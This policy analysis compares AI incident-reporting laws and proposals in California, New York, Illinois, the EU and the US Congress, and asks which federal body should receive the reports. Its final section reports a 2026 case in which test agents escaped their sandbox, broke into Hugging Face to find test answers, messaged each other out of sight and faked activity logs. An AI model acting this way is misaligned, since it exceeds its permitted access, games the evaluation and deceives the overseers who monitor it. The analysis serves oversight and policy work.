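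A short first report has some merit, because a company that is still trying to remove an intruder should not spend three days on paperwork, and an official can telephone to ask for more. New York and Illinois make that call easier by requiring large developers to register and name three contacts. But no law requires the company to send a fuller account once the emergency is over. The EU's Code of Practice is better on this point because it requires updates and eventually an analysis of the causes, including any safeguards that failed. It also calls for patterns connected with the incident, such as data on near misses.

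New York might be able to require more reporting without a new law. The statute lets the state's office consider additional reporting requirements, and gives information produced after an incident as an example. The office could require a follow-up report after 30 days on the cause of the incident and the repairs. It probably could not rewrite the definition of a critical safety incident under this power, so developers would still not have to report a theft of model weights that injured no one.

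All three states must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. A hospital attacked by a model could file its own account, which officials could compare with the developer's. Officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

### Confidential summaries of risk inside the company

New York and Illinois also copied California's requirement that large developers regularly summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries go to the same offices as incident reports, except in Illinois, where they go only to the emergency agency.

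This duty could be the most useful one for cybersecurity in the state laws. An unreleased model may already be in use on the same network that holds the weights, and officials could learn of the danger from a summary months before the public hears of the model.

How much a summary contains depends on the assessment behind it. A useful summary might state that the company has given an unreleased model access to its code, that the model can find new software flaws, and that staff review its actions before it reaches the systems holding the weights. A company could instead write only that it had assessed its internal use and considered the catastrophic risk low. Neither the laws' text nor the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion clearly rules out such a brief summary. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an evasive summary carries less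 legal risk for the company than a dishonest one.

The schedule is also flexible. In California, a developer may change the three-month interval to another "reasonable" one by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York requires its office to agree to the change, and Illinois also refers to its agency's agreement. A developer in California could propose reporting every six months, and a model might already have a successor by the time the report describes it.

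New York allows its office to pass the summaries to other government bodies, while California does not expressly let officials forward them to the federal government. A federal agency seeking information about an unreleased model might therefore have more success asking New York than California, even though most of the leading developers are based in California.

### How California is running the system

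California has opened a secure website where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially and developers can also submit their summaries, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The center is the Office of Emergency Services' hub for cyber threats, so the reports at least reach people who routinely deal with intrusions.

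It is much harder to tell what happens to the reports afterwards. The California Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Even that report will be difficult to interpret if the numbers are small. A count of zero could mean that developers had a safe year, that they did not report incidents, or that the definition excluded what went wrong. The annual report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries.

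The office also has limited power to act on what it reads. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the office lacks clear authority to make companies change their behaviour, and that both it and the Attorney General need access to specialized expertise. If a summary described a dangerous but lawful practice, officials could ask the company to stop but might not be able to force it to. The office shows at least one sign of acquiring expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote a long study of how to put the law into practice, now works there.

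That study, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. On this view, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then checks their claims. The study lists how to sort incident information among the choices California must make early, and concludes that the state will need to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a fair standard for judging the law, and a two-sentence report about a few rare kinds of event does not obviously meet it.

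By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invites public comments on those terms. SB 53 does not require the department to review the definition that matters most here, "critical safety incident". New York's and Illinois's offices will have a broader task, since their annual reports must include any recommended changes to their states' laws, but the first reports are not due until 2028 and 2029.

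The state laws leave room for a federal replacement. California may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, and the developer would then not have to report to the state. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of every report at the same time as they send the report to federal officials. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. Congress has considered bills that could replace the state requirements but has not passed one.

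### General cybersecurity laws

A break-in at an AI developer is also an ordinary cyber incident, so rules written for other industries may apply. Several have shorter deadlines than the AI laws, but it is often unclear whether they cover AI developers.

**NIS2**, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires organizations in listed sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. The list does not include AI model development, but it does include cloud computing and data-centre services, and a developer that sells access to its model over the internet might count as a cloud provider. If it does, a theft of its model weights would almost certainly be significant, because the detailed EU rules for cloud companies define significant incidents to include those that could expose the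 company's trade secrets.

The directive works through national laws, which EU countries had to adopt by October 2024. In May 2025, the European Commission formally warned 19 countries that had not fully adopted them, including Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic have European subsidiaries. A developer's duties may therefore depend on where in the EU it is based as well as on what it sells.

The EU's **Cyber Resilience Act** covers software and devices sold in the EU. Most of it applies only from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer has 24 hours to warn a national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of a flaw in its product that attackers are already exploiting or a severe incident that affects the product's security. An AI company's phone app, or a coding tool that customers install on their computers, would probably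 count as a product. Model weights on the company's own servers less clearly count as one, and copying them does not necessarily make an app less secure. The law would be more relevant if the intruder could also send customers a malicious update.

**CIRCIA.** Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. It requires companies in critical sectors to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved its target to May 2026.

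The rule that CISA proposed in 2024 to implement CIRCIA could cover a large AI developer as part of the information technology sector, even though it has no category for AI. A theft of model weights could also qualify as a "substantial" loss of confidentiality, even if no one was injured. If CISA kept both features in its final rule, CIRCIA would cover much of what the state laws leave out. If CISA narrowed the rule to companies that run power stations or water systems, many AI developers would not be covered.

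**Securities disclosure.** Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Companies must decide this without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. Banking groups asked the commission in 2025 to withdraw the rule, arguing in part that early disclosure can help attackers.

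The rule applies to Google's parent company, Meta and Microsoft, but it will apply to OpenAI and Anthropic only once they list their shares. Unlike the AI laws, it bases disclosure on how much an incident matters to investors. A company worth trillions might decide that the theft of one model would not matter much to its investors, even if the thief could use that model to attack thousands of other organizations. A company that does disclose a theft need not give technical details that would hinder its response.

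### A stolen model, traced through the rules

A hypothetical American developer has revenues of $3 billion and is privately owned. It has its European headquarters in Brussels and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its strongest public model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and is available in California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the developer's security staff confirm that someone used a former contractor's account to copy all the model's weights. The intruder took no customer data, damaged nothing and did not ask for money. Nobody was hurt, and no AI model took part in the theft.

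| Who might be told | Rule | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium's cybersecurity authority | NIS2 | Warning by 9 a.m. on March 2; fuller notice by March 4; final report by April 4 | Only if the developer counts as a cloud provider |
| European AI Office | AI Act and Code of Practice | First report by March 6, then updates at least every four weeks | The Code includes the theft of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches |
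| ENISA and a national response team | Cyber Resilience Act | Probably never | The theft did not make the company's apps less secure |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | No report due | No death or injury |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act | No report due | No death or injury |
| Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | SB 315 | No report due | No death or injury |
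| CISA | CIRCIA | By March 4, but only if a final rule is in force and covers the developer | Possible substantial loss of confidentiality |
| Investors and the public | Securities disclosure | No report due | The developer is not listed |
| Other developers and customers | None | No report due | No rule requires it |

The AI Office is therefore the only recipient that would clearly expect a report, and even this would be less certain if the developer had not signed the Code. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. It does not mention stolen weights, so a non-signatory could argue that it had nothing to report yet.

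Unless CIRCIA applied, the developer could comply with all these rules without telling any American government body. It might still call the FBI, since investigators could help trace the thief. But officials in Washington would depend on the company's judgment, or on their European counterparts, to learn that a rival government might have one of America's most powerful models.

If the developer were publicly listed and decided on Wednesday, March 3, that the theft was material, it would have to publish a notice by Tuesday, March 9. Government officials could then read the notice like anyone else.

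An employee could also report the theft to the state. SB 53 protects a security engineer who tells the Attorney General about it if her job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents and she reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company itself could stay silent about the theft in California, but it could not falsely claim in its next public report that nobody had obtained its weights if this misled readers about catastrophic risk.

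Suppose that in September 2027 criminals use the stolen copy to attack a hospital, and a patient dies because doctors cannot reach her records. The March theft has arguably resulted in a death, although a lawyer might argue that the later attack caused it. If the theft did, New York and Illinois would require a report within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe so, and California within 15 days of the developer discovering it. But the copy runs on the criminals' own machines, so the developer has no logs of what they asked it to do. Unless investigators recognize the model and tell the developer, it may never learn that it has an incident to report.

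## Which US federal body should receive the reports?

Four federal bodies could plausibly receive reports from frontier developers: the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump unveiled in early October 2026. No current law clearly designates any of them to receive the reports. The Force has told companies to report anyway, and members of Congress have drafted several bills that would settle the question differently.

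### What the Force has asked for

The Force takes its name from "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its test models had misused government systems, the Force announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It called this process "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it did not make clear what would happen to companies that did not comply.

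The statement also lacks most elements of a workable reporting duty. It does not define an incident, so a company cannot tell whether to report an attack that failed. "Immediately" might mean within an hour or after an investigation. The statement does not list what a report should contain or limit what officials may do with it.

The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and asked Michael to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

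Such a system could cover more than the state laws do, because a theft of model weights is a breach even if no one gets hurt. But people try to jailbreak public models all the time, so Michael will need a threshold to avoid thousands of trivial reports.

### Whether companies have to obey

White House officials can create a legal duty for private companies only through a power that Congress has granted or a contract. The Force's statement cites no statute, but it mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, apparently the accord that Trump signed in September with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. That accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and deals largely with measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has called it "morally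 binding", but that would not allow a court to fine a company for breaking it.

A developer would still take a risk by ignoring the Force. Earlier in 2026 the government used export controls to restrict one of Anthropic's releases, and it could pressure other companies in similar ways. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that publicly promised to report every incident and then hid one might face a case. The president could go further and invoke the Defense Production Act, as the Commerce Department did for its compulsory survey of developers in 2024, though the Force has not said that he will.

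The Force still has no legal power to enforce its demand, which for now amounts to strong political pressure. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force to organize criminal and civil cases involving AI and to act as the department's main contact with the Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). But prosecutors can enforce only existing laws, and on December 4 AP still listed mandatory incident reporting among the ideas before Congress.

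The new task force may also make companies more guarded in their reports, because its leaders include the head of the FTC and it has a direct channel to federal prosecutors. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report can help a regulator or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep such a report short.

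### Two kinds of incident, three agencies

On October 16, the day after the Force's meeting, the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents.

The document introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident, so an agent that breaks into a hospital's network causes both. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

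According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should send CISA any cyber report that the law requires, and voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. The administration has renamed NIST's centre from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

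This division depends on knowing the cause of an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies do not count it as a control incident when an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. But a company that finds its agent inside somebody else's network may need days to work out whether an attacker sent it there. The cause is worth recording in the final report, but it is a poor basis for choosing which body to notify first.

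Theft of model weights by a person also fits the scheme poorly. It is a cyber incident, not a control incident, so the developer would have to report it only if another law required it, as CISA's pending rule for critical infrastructure might.

### How the candidates compare

Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to have technical skill, secure storage, independence and the power to act. None of the four bodies has all of these.

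| Body | Technical skill | Secure storage | Legal power over developers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Good on testing models and setting standards | Used to handling trade secrets | Export controls; more if Congress grants it | Promotes American industry as well as regulating it |
| NSA | Best on hacking | Built for classified material | Very little over private companies | May want to exploit the flaws it learns of |
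| CISA | Good on intrusions and repairs, less so on how models behave | Used to handling companies' confidential reports | Some, once its reporting rule takes effect | Mainly a helper, with little stake in the result |
| Super Intelligence Force | Borrowed from other agencies | Not yet announced | None of its own | Led by four of the president's officials |

**Commerce** has the advantage that its AI centre already studies the models themselves. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST, the department's standards agency, is also rewriting its core guidance on incident response to cover AI. NIST is considering adding a separate part on malfunctions and other unintended actions, so even the government's best-placed technical office is still working out how to investigate these events. NIST writes voluntary standards and does not enforce rules, so Congress would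 have to give enforcement to another part of the department.

The department's independence is harder to defend. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating an Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling of AI chips. After Nvidia's legal team contacted the agents, the case moved to the Justice Department. A department spokesman said it followed proper procedure. Even so, Commerce wants American AI companies to sell more abroad, so it may hesitate to act on a report that embarrasses one of them.

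**The NSA** would understand a report of a foreign state's intrusion better than anyone else, and it already decides which models are good enough at hacking to fall under the June executive order's voluntary testing scheme. It could keep reports on classified networks, but the people who need a warning, such as a hospital's network manager, usually have no security clearance. Somebody would have to write an unclassified version for them first, which takes time.

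**CISA** has the contacts to deliver such a warning because it already helps hospitals, utilities and local governments defend themselves. Its weakness is limited capacity. A Senate spending proposal would give the agency about $2.68 billion for 2027, including more than $60 million to hire for critical positions, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The total is only about $77 million above the previous year's budget, and AI developers would compete for the agency's attention with every other sector it serves.

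**The Force** can get a chief executive on the phone and make several agencies work together, which is valuable in a crisis. It looks much less suitable as a permanent home for sensitive files. Its charter sets a 120-day time limit, and its remit, as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*, is to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". Neither makes clear who would keep the reports in two years.

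Michael works at the Pentagon and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, but neither position guarantees that the reports would be stored safely. In November 2026 the public learned that hackers had broken into an unclassified system used by the CIA and Clayton's office. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* explains that access to the system could reveal which subjects American analysts were studying. Hackers also got into the Air Force's cloud system earlier in the year, though a source in Business Standard's *Hackers breach US Air Force cloud system, but critical operations safe* called that breach a minor nuisance. The Air Force intruders reached no classified systems, so the risk would depend on where in the Pentagon the reports were kept. An early-warning system on an ordinary government cloud would be an attractive target.

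### One recipient or several

A developer whose agent has broken into a hospital during a test could now have to consider reporting to CISA, two specialist centres and the Force, and eventually to Michael's new system. The engineers trying to stop the agent would also have to answer questions from each office.

A single recipient would spare them that. It would also be more likely to notice patterns. If three developers lose control of agents through the same flaw in a popular testing tool, and each tells a different agency, all three agencies may treat the event as a one-off. Having one recipient would also mean fewer copies of the reports to steal, and no agency could excuse inaction by assuming that another was handling the matter.

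The case against a single recipient is that everything would depend on one office. If its leaders don't want to upset an important company, they may not pass a warning on. One successful break-in would expose every developer's reports. The table also shows that any agency Congress chose would be weak in some respect. For example, the NSA is bad at warning hospitals, and CISA is not the best judge of whether a model deceived its testers.

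Having developers file each report once, with a single office, would avoid much of this. That office would have to pass the relevant parts on within hours, to CISA if outsiders needed a warning and to the NSA if a foreign state seemed to be involved. The law would need to require this forwarding, because an office that is only allowed to share reports could also withhold them. Commerce seems the most suitable recipient if it gets new legal powers and a secure system, mainly because it can study the models and has less interest than the NSA in leaving flaws unfixed. The choice is close, though, and an underfunded Commerce office would be worse than a well-funded CISA.

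### Telling an agency within 24 hours

The recipient also needs enough staff to act quickly. In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025) argues that developers should notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate an emergency response. Ortega bases the plan on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models.

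Under the plan, the developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim in it might be that the model cannot help a novice write working ransomware. Anything that later weakened a claim would count as an incident. If the developer found a conversation in which the model had given a novice working ransomware, it would have to tell the agency within a day, even if nobody had used the ransomware yet.

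After containing the danger, the agency would investigate with access to the model and its documentation. It could then order every relevant developer to change its security or safety procedures. California's office has no clear power to do that.

Ortega's definition covers near misses that California's law would not. But the developer writes the claims, and a company that claimed very little would have very little to report, so the agency would have to read each case before release and reject vague ones. The plan also covers only models that the public can already use. Ortega accepts that developers could in principle write cases for internal models too, and they would have to for the agency to learn about the strongest models.

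A report within 24 hours is early enough for an agency to help. If somebody copied a developer's weights on Monday morning, officials could ask cloud companies on Tuesday to look for a new customer renting enough processors to run the model. By the following Monday, the thief might have moved the copy abroad. First reports made this quickly will often be wrong, and officials would have to accept "we don't know yet" as an answer.

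### The bills in Congress

Congress could name a recipient in law. The table compares two introduced bills on incidents, one introduced bill on testing models before release, and a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress.

| Proposal | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; police in emergencies | A critical safety incident, including any theft of weights or loss of control | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Bars state duties on frontier AI incident reporting |
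| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, weight theft and some near misses | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing serious harm | Leaves state reporting laws in place |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under rules written by Commerce | Plans to release a covered model or a substantially modified version | Before deployment; the review lasts 30 days and may take 30 more | None reported |
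| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | A major safety incident, or an imminent risk found by an outside evaluator | 72 hours for the evaluator | Overrides some state laws, including on incident reporting |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House. It borrows much of its wording from California's SB 53 but drops the condition that someone must be killed or injured before a developer has to report a theft of weights or a loss of control. Current rules don't clearly require the developer to report the hypothetical theft of March 1, 2027 to any American authority. Under the act, the developer would have to report it to the Commerce Department by 9 a.m. on March 4.

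The required report is about as short as California's, but the Under Secretary could demand more by regulation. Developers would also have to send the department the unredacted text of any safety framework they published with redactions. No state official routinely receives that text. The penalty for a violation could reach $1 million for each day it continued, so a developer that reported a theft a month late would risk a $30 million penalty. Under SB 53, it would risk $1 million if that law covered the theft.

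Some details of the bill would make Commerce a weaker recipient than it could be. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and could presumably pressure them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, which would be a useful check if the federal office did nothing, but each one that opted in would add another place from which the reports could be stolen. The bill's section on incident reports doesn't mention CISA or the NSA. It limits access to staff with a specific need to know, so the department would have to decide whether staff at another agency qualify.

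The bill would also let Commerce act on what it learned. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. Fines for disobeying could reach $10 million a day. These powers make the reports more useful to the public, but may make companies more nervous about filing them.

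The main dispute is over state law. According to the summary, the bill would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties, and its targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers would gain a single national rule, but New York could no longer use its power to ask for fuller reports. In November, Lau and colleagues relayed news that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill, was redrafting it to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also cover more incidents and require disclosures when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

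Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), covers more kinds of event. Developers would have to report attempts to steal model weights that had a credible chance of success, models that try to evade human oversight, and models' ability to speed up serious cyberattacks. The same recipient would therefore get reports on both incidents and models' hacking skill.

The bill includes near misses, but only those in which luck or an outsider prevented the harm. Suppose a developer leaves its model weights in an unprotected cloud folder for a month and, by luck, no thief finds them. The developer would have to report this if a theft was reasonably likely. If its own alarm had detected the problem on the first day, the near-miss provision would not apply. This limit reduces paperwork, but officials would hear only about safeguards that failed, and not learn which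 ones worked and are worth copying. The October practices define near misses more broadly.

Seven days is a long time to wait for a report of a stolen model, which the bill partly addresses by directing the Secretary to require faster reports when serious harm is imminent or under way. The Secretary would then have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. They would also learn of any supplementary report within 30 days. As written, though, the bill seems to leave a gap, because Congress might not hear about an incident that posed no immediate danger if the company never sent a supplementary report.

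This notice to Congress is the bill's best safeguard against a recipient that ignores warnings. However, most of the ten members notified are leaders or chairs from the majority party, and they may not want to embarrass the administration when their party holds the White House. Moran's bill would also let the Secretary subpoena records and impose penalties of up to $2 million a day.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, though they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the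 capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews.

The bill has the NSA do what it does best, judging how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. It would not work as an incident-reporting law, because it applies only when a company plans to release a model. It would not require a company to tell anyone if an unreleased model escaped from a test. The bill would also give an intelligence agency a say over commercial products, and the agency's secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to check whether its objections were sound.

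Anthropic's draft bill would have developers report major incidents to the Commerce Department and let outside evaluators warn of dangers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only Commerce could try to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. It would have to show that the model could soon cause harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or badly hurt or more than $1 billion in losses. The court requirement protects companies against a political vendetta, a reasonable worry when one official both receives reports and issues orders. But Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale, so Commerce might collect many reports that it could do little about. Anthropic also has a stake in the bill, which would regulate it.

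These proposals would be hard to combine. The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's emergency orders the only way for a federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model. Either could conflict with Gottheimer's plan to let the NSA hold up a release. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

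Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed combining mandatory breach reporting with a new, independent AI safety agency, which could receive the reports instead of an existing body. In principle, the agency could have all four qualities that Kolt and colleagues ask for. But it would need years to hire experts and build secure systems, so an existing office would have to take the reports in the meantime.

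None of the introduced bills is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse, and Democrats will then control both houses while Trump remains president. A federal reporting duty has some support in both parties: the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both, and Moran, a Republican, now co-chairs a cross-party caucus on AI safety. But AP reported in December that lawmakers still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones. Until they settle that, a developer that wants to report a stolen model to the federal government will have to choose which body to tell.

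## Would these rules have caught the break-ins by AI agents in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into computer systems they were not authorized to enter, often during training or testing. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), none of these break-ins clearly met the threshold for a mandatory report under state law. The public found out because a developer chose to announce an incident, an attacked company noticed it, or researchers and journalists went looking.

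### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. The agents used software flaws and exposed login details to get out of their sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

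| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed at around this time | None known |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the activity to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop | None known |
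| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders | JFrog, which makes the service's software, on July 6 |
| July 7–8 | Hacking tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again a day later | Apparently nobody | None known |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion but not its source | Law enforcement, by July 16 |
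| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether it was affected | The public knew of the attack but not whose agents were responsible | The public |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network | OpenAI's investigators | None known |
| July 20 | OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its role | Everyone | The public |

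OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details the agents had used, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk by OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that Hugging Face had shut the intruders out days earlier.

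OpenAI had at least three warnings before the break-in. It now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The agents had been leaving each other messages on the internal service since May, and OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance.

JFrog is the only outsider that OpenAI is known to have told before the break-in, and OpenAI told it within about a day of finding the compromise. Security staff are used to telling a software maker about a flaw in its product and know whom to contact. OpenAI's staff had no equally familiar procedure for agents attacking the company's own network.

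### Whether California required a report

The break-in caused no death, injury or catastrophe, so it could qualify as a critical safety incident only under the part of the state definition that covers deceiving the developer. Arnold and Llerena divide that part into three required elements and doubt that the break-in met all of them.

One element is that the model used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply tried every available way to complete the task. A later outside review found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, deception is now much easier to show.

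The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, and nothing suggests that it was trying to make the agents deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably meets this requirement. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad.

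The hardest element to prove is that the deception demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of one that kills dozens of people. They add that most improvements in a model make its actions potentially more harmful, so greater hacking ability alone is weak evidence of a material increase in catastrophic risk.

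One could reasonably argue that the law would cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and they had also evaded OpenAI's controls. The same behaviour directed at a power company could have been much more harmful. But the law does not specify what officials should compare the risk with, so a company could answer that everyone already knew its models could hack.

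California officials sided with the narrower reading. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The full technical reports came out 16 days later, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

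This timing illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the definition. Officials need an investigation to find out whether a model deceived anyone or increased a catastrophic risk, but the law requires a report only if it did. A developer that investigates less may therefore have less to report.

The narrow scope was partly a political choice. In 2025, lawmakers weakened a requirement to report hacking incidents so that it applied only when somebody suffered physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. State Senator Scott Wiener believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in.

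Even if the break-in had qualified, the report would have added little. If the 15 days ran from July 20, when OpenAI realized what had happened, the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement. It could also have contained less detail than the announcement.

California has learned more by investigating. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for allegedly failing to protect the public from its agents. The state claims in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had disclosed publicly.

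OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. A court has not yet tested the state's count of incidents, which may include minor events. Bonta also complained that OpenAI gave too little detail about dozens of the incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). An investigation with legal powers therefore produced a count but few details, and under the state's reading of SB 53, the reporting office might not have received even the count.

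### What European officials received

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Fischer and Presta write that the European AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office anything. Fischer and Presta point out that the break-in arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the harms the definition lists. The European Commission's guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

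*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An incident could fall outside the rules in at least two ways. An agent might enter a company's network, look around and leave without causing serious harm. Or the agent might run on a model that the developer has never released, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to an internal research prototype. If that model had acted without GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the attack.

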